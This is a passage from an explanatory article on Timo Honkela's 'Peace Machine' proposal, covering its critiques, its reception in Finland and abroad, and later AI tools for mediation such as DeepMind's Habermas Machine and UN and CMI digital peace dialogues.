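Hirblinger, who studied AI in peace processes, also warned that hard-to-measure subjective factors limit such tools, and proposed combining the tools with human mediators. *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022) found significant progress in analysing data about the conflicts surrounding peace talks, but very little research on using machine learning to analyse the talks themselves.

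### When it is better not to know

Showing people that they mean different things by the same word can end a false disagreement, but it also exposes real disagreements that had looked like agreement. Often this is still worth doing. If an engaged couple both want children "soon", but one means next year and the other means in ten years, they should find out before the wedding.

Diplomats, however, sometimes leave a term vague on purpose. After the Six-Day War of 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as allowing a partial withdrawal, while Arab states could read it as requiring a full one. If a machine had made the members settle the meaning first, there might have been no resolution. But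 because the wording was vague, the parties have argued about it ever since.

Honkela's hope for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights runs into a similar difficulty. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights at a UNESCO meeting, on the condition that nobody asked them why. The declaration uses the term human "dignity" without defining it. If a program asked every government for its definition, the declaration might become clearer but lose some of its supporters.

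Hämäläinen and Honkela wrote that the system might guide a person to be unclear, to leave room for helpful interpretations, or might point out that a key term needed meaning negotiation. Allowing for ambiguity seems sensible, and it answers the objection that the machine must expose everything. But someone then has to decide which differences the machine reveals. If the program detects that two people have misunderstood each other and doesn't tell them, it is managing them as well as informing them.

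### Privacy and power

Honkela himself told the University of Helsinki that the loss of privacy was a disadvantage of a machine that takes in everything a person says and writes. But he argued that people already let social media analyse them, so the right incentives could solve the problem.

The incentives are weaker than this suggests. A social media account is useful as soon as a person's friends have joined, but a model of someone's vocabulary helps in a quarrel only if the other person has one too. People in a bitter quarrel have the least reason to share that data. In a divorce, a sensible lawyer would tell the husband not to give years of his conversations to a system that his wife also uses. The recordings would also include people who never agreed to take part, such as others at the dinner table.

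Social media also set a troubling precedent. In March 2018, five months after the book came out, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. A Peace Machine would hold data more useful to a campaign than a list of likes. If a party knew what "fair" meant to each voter, it could use the same models that detect false agreement to produce it, for example by promising fair taxes in words that each voter would understand in their own way.

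Even a well-meant system would influence its users. Hämäläinen and Honkela wrote that helping people understand one another is a task "with a persuasive goal". They also wrote that the machine should sometimes catch people off guard, because people in a very polarised dispute are not open to the other side's opinions. Surprise may work, but it gives people less chance to decide whether they want to be persuaded. Keeping a conversation calm can also favour one side. If a worker complains about unpaid overtime and an assistant run by the employer changes the subject, this will prevent an outburst, but the worker will still not be paid for the overtime.

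Honkela comes closest to answering this in *Luonnontieteellinen ja humanistinen näkökulma tekoälytutkimukseen*. He wrote that the issue was what the people who control the machines do with their opportunities, and whether society can regulate the development wisely. He did not yet see machines taking power for themselves as the issue. He was probably right about where the danger lies, but his answer makes the Peace Machine depend on good regulators, which countries in conflict often lack. Engineers could reduce the risk by keeping each person's model on that person's own phone and sharing only comparisons of words the person has approved. That would limit what an operator could collect, though the operator would still design the assistant's advice.

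Honkela's horizon of about a hundred years leaves time to work out such rules and earn people's trust. That long horizon is a weaker answer to the commitment problem or to deliberate ambiguity in treaties, because immature technology causes neither.

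## Reception in Finland and abroad, and later AI systems for dialogue

Much of the early comment on *Rauhankone* was about its author rather than its argument. Helsingin Sanomat, Finland's largest daily newspaper, called it an exceptional non-fiction book partly because of "its strongly personal nature", a line that Ahlback Agency uses to promote the book. France Roque, whose firm bought the French rights, said in a statement published by the agency that the story of Honkela's life would help a wide audience understand the heart of a technical subject.

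Pekka Haavisto, who knew peace talks at first hand from his time as the European Union's envoy to Sudan, endorsed the idea. He wrote that so many new war machines were being built, and "finally someone is creating a peace machine". He was also impressed that Honkela wanted to leave something useful behind when he knew his time was short. The endorsement suggests that people who work in mediation could imagine a use for such tools, but Haavisto was writing about what the machine might do one day and had no working system to judge.

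*Merry Christmas, cyborgs*, a reader's blog post from December 2017, called the book's task bold and its basic idea simple "in principle". The blogger compared the book with *Homo Deus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes "dataism", the belief that data and algorithms are valuable in themselves. Honkela's proposal doesn't need that belief, since it treats data about language as a way to help the people who speak it. The blogger had never met Honkela, but wrote that their grandmother had apparently been his first primary school teacher in Kalajoki.

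Nivala's comparison with Leibniz, in a 2019 article for the Finnish philosophy journal *niin & näin*, was more sceptical. He described a history of AI full of grand plans that nobody managed to carry out, and thought progress might well stall again for years or decades. He also wrote that neural networks still did not understand the context of what people say. Those technical doubts now look weaker, since language models handle context well enough for much of what Honkela's communication tools would have to do.

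### The exchange with Kari Enqvist

In 2018 Honkela argued publicly about AI in general with Kari Enqvist, a cosmologist at the University of Helsinki. Enqvist had written a column for Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, and Honkela replied in the fifth issue that year of *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, a Finnish journal of science and scholarship. In the reply, *Luonnontieteellinen ja humanistinen näkökulma tekoälytutkimukseen*, he said he was leaving aside how AI might promote peace.

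Honkela objected to the common complaint, which he also found in Enqvist's column, that machine learning produces only narrow skills and rarely has enough data. He wrote that no person has unlimited data either, and that data from a million or a billion people could train programs to drive lorries, diagnose illnesses or find a good advertising slogan. Such programs could do more and more jobs better than people without feeling or understanding anything. He was right about the trend. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and language models write a good deal of advertising.

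Enqvist had ended his column by saying that the human world was changing, perhaps more than at any time since industrialisation, and that he wished people knew how to prepare. Honkela thought the "perhaps" understated the change. He also thought people could prepare through research across disciplines, better political processes, and a broad education for everyone that went beyond courses in machine learning.

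Enqvist (2018) answered in the next issue. He expected a new aristocracy of people with digital and AI skills to hold its position, and left open what the other 90 percent would do. He wrote that he would gladly be wrong, but that AI development was already under way while philosophers argued over definitions and visionaries like Honkela described the fine things that ought to be done. He said laboratories were quietly planning autonomous war robots and a society of constant surveillance.

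The two men agreed more than their tone suggests. Both expected a great change and worried about how the people in control of the technology would use it. They disagreed about whether describing a better outcome does much to bring it about. Enqvist's reply on this point also applies to the Peace Machine, although he was not discussing it, because armies have far more money for AI than mediators do, however well the machine is designed.

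Honkela had called the column narrow and lacking in vision, but at the end of his reply he apologised in case he had hurt Enqvist's feelings and wrote that ideas may fight but people should not.

### Lectures, translations and Honkela's death

Honkela presented his idea to peace mediators in a keynote speech in Helsinki in April 2017, before the book came out. Al Jazeera reported on the speech. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant described him as a man who wanted to use AI for "peace, real peace".

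Honkela presented the Peace Machine in Tokyo in June 2018. According to the Finnish Institute in Japan's *Professor Timo Honkela presented the Peace Machine Concept in a 2-day seminar*, he discussed it at the Finnish embassy on 19 June with Shugo Nakamura, a professor at Toyo University, and lectured on his book at the university the next day. Business Finland, the state agency that promotes Finnish trade and innovation, supported the event. Finland may therefore have seen the Peace Machine as good publicity for its technology as well as a contribution to peace.

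Ahlback Agency's *Peace Machine* lists sales of rights to Koolibri in Estonia and Éditions Saint-Simon in France, though a sale of rights doesn't guarantee that a translation appears. An older page on the agency's site also lists HarperCollins as the buyer of world English rights. That page looks like an unfinished template, since it opens with random letters, gives the wrong Finnish publisher, and includes a second list of sales without HarperCollins. The agency has an English translation to show to publishers, but its main page for the book lists no English-language buyer. Most people outside Finland who know the idea probably learned of it through interviews, lectures and summaries.

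Honkela died on 9 May 2020. Keskipohjanmaa, a newspaper in the region where he grew up, reported the death of the AI researcher from Kalajoki the next day. Interest in his subject surged after his death. *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024), published by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, dates the surge from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator of recent years is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals. The system's task is to find wording that the members of a small group can accept, which is also one of the tasks in Honkela's million-person meeting.

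Each member first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to write several candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner based on the predicted rankings. The members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the machine uses them to revise it.

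Suppose a group of five must choose whether to lower the voting age for all elections, lower it for local elections only, or leave it at 18. Two members prefer the options in that order, two prefer them in the reverse order, and the fifth likes the local option best. Multi-objective optimisation alone could not settle this choice, but the researchers' rule, the Schulze method, always selects an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. The local option beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one person put it first.

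The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The team obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

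The 56 percent result is a modest lead, since 50 percent would mean no preference, and the human mediators were people recruited for the study, not professionals. Group members also gave their reasons to the machine and never spoke to each other, which is quite different from the discussion Habermas had in mind. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, accept that people rate such statements highly, but argue that combining views in a text doesn't replace a human facilitator's ability to understand and adapt.

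For Honkela's purposes, the machine's biggest gap is that it does not check for false agreement. It searches for wording that people will endorse, and people may endorse a statement because it is vague. The round of criticism helps only if a member notices the vagueness and objects to it.

In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, and expected the discussion to be worse. DeepMind's volunteers had already agreed to take part, so their good opinion of the machine doesn't show how the public would respond to it.

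### Larger meetings and better phrasing

Cities have begun to try something closer to the million-person meeting. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked its residents what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part. They proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them through Pol.is, a program that groups people by how they vote. Jigsaw, a part of Google, used a language model to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them.

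That is far more agreement than American politics would suggest, and some of it is surely real. But the residents voted on one another's sentences without discussing them, so some of it may be false agreement. Honkela's plan had people talk in small groups first, which takes more of their time but lets them ask what the others mean.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) tested something very similar to Honkela's assistant for difficult conversations. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun control to chat online. In some pairs, one person had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested other ways to phrase a message before sending it. The suggestions might restate what the partner had said, acknowledge the partner's view, or make the message more polite. The person could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

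People whose partners had an assistant thought the conversations went better and were more willing to respect the other side's right to its opinions. Their views on gun control did not systematically change. The better conversations are good evidence for Honkela's claim that phrasing can calm a conversation, and the lack of a systematic change in views eases the worry that such an assistant would covertly persuade people. But the two sides still wanted different laws, so calmer conversations may do little to settle the disagreement.

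### Digital peace dialogues

These experiments took place in peaceful countries. The United Nations has used AI in actual conflicts since 2020, when its envoy's office for Yemen consulted hundreds of people from civil society through a commercial program called Remesh. They could give their views anonymously on a ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian needs, and the program helped analyse the answers for the UN's mediators. The UN mission in Libya held similar dialogues in 2020 and 2021. Wählisch and Kufus report that the Libyans called for an end to foreign intervention and for the country's divided institutions to unite. The dialogues made a shared wish visible, which is what Honkela wanted from large meetings. But the foreign powers in Libya could understand that wish without AI, and understanding it gave them no reason to leave.

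Martin Wählisch is a researcher at the University of Birmingham, and Felix Kufus works for CMI, the Helsinki peace foundation that former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari founded. Both previously worked on such dialogues at the UN. They distinguish programs that moderate a discussion, programs that interview people, and programs that analyse what people have said. Under their framework, organisers choose tools according to the number of participants, their digital skills, who might be left out, how dangerous it is to take part, and how much of the work the AI should do.

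Poor internet access can keep people out of online dialogues. At the end of 2020, about two-thirds of people in Colombia's cities had a steady connection, but less than a quarter of those in the countryside did. An online dialogue about peace would have missed many of the people who lived where much of the fighting had taken place. Wählisch and Kufus therefore recommend combining online and offline meetings, or letting people use the advanced software through something simple, such as a WhatsApp chat.

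AI systems may also give different answers in different languages. In a 2024 study, Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about deaths in Israeli airstrikes. Its estimates were on average 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. A Peace Machine that advised each side in its own language could therefore give them different facts and cause a disagreement. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the figure may not hold for current models, but mediators would need to check for such gaps before relying on a model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism warned more broadly in 2024 that the assumptions built into peace tools could repeat past mistakes.

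Wählisch and Kufus also question how much of a peace dialogue people should automate. Many such dialogues aim more to build trust than to reach a conclusion, and trust grows as people get to know each other and acknowledge past harm. If a militia commander apologises to a village and the villagers learn that an AI assistant wrote the apology, they will probably think less of it, even if the wording is perfect. Honkela's emotional tools seem safer before or after such a meeting than during it. Research on mental health chatbots, which Wählisch and Kufus also cite, gives some support for this use. Some users valued having a patient, non-judgemental listener, and a few preferred it to human help.

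CMI has used several of these tools. Monocle reports that CMI used Remesh to learn what women in Sudan wanted from peace talks, and the Inclus platform to show Yemeni political groups where they agreed and disagreed. The second use is close to Honkela's idea of helping parties look for a common solution. Monocle also describes Project Didi in Israel, which studies why parties reject a peace deal at one time and later accept the same terms. In such cases, explaining the terms more clearly might not have helped much, because the parties' circumstances had to change first.

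CMI's most detailed example comes from a later project in Yemen, with young people from seven political parties. A WhatsApp chatbot asked them about their vision for the country, and they replied in voice messages in Yemeni Arabic. An AI program sorted the answers and looked for patterns of agreement and disagreement, while human mediators kept control of the process. Participants chose what to tell the chatbot, so the project avoided much of the privacy problem of a machine that listens to everything people say, but it also gathered much less information about how each of them uses words.

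Kufus presented this work at a seminar that CMI held in Helsinki on 3 December 2025. According to CMI (2026), Adam Schumacher of the AI Objectives Institute, which develops the analysis tool Talk to the City, said there that an AI-supported survey of young people in Yemen had reached a response rate of 94 percent. That is very high for any survey and suggests that people in a dangerous place will use such a tool if they trust the organisers, but it doesn't show whether the parties moved closer together.

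Other speakers were cautious about what AI could do. Hayk Toroyan, an adviser at CMI, said it could bring the concerns of border regions into talks that politicians in the capital usually dominate, but could not grasp the sensitivities of every conflict. Wählisch said there was no "press here for peace" button. He also observed that armed forces had long embraced new technology while peacebuilders hesitated. Enqvist had told Honkela something similar seven years earlier, but Wählisch was more hopeful because non-engineers can now build their own AI tools.

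Janne Taalas, who heads CMI, told the seminar that Finland could become "the centre for AI for peace". CMI's account of the day does not mention Honkela, who had spoken to mediators in the same city in 2017. The Yemen project resembles parts of Honkela's proposal, but its designers may well have reached the same ideas independently, since mediators had long wanted to hear from more people than they could meet.
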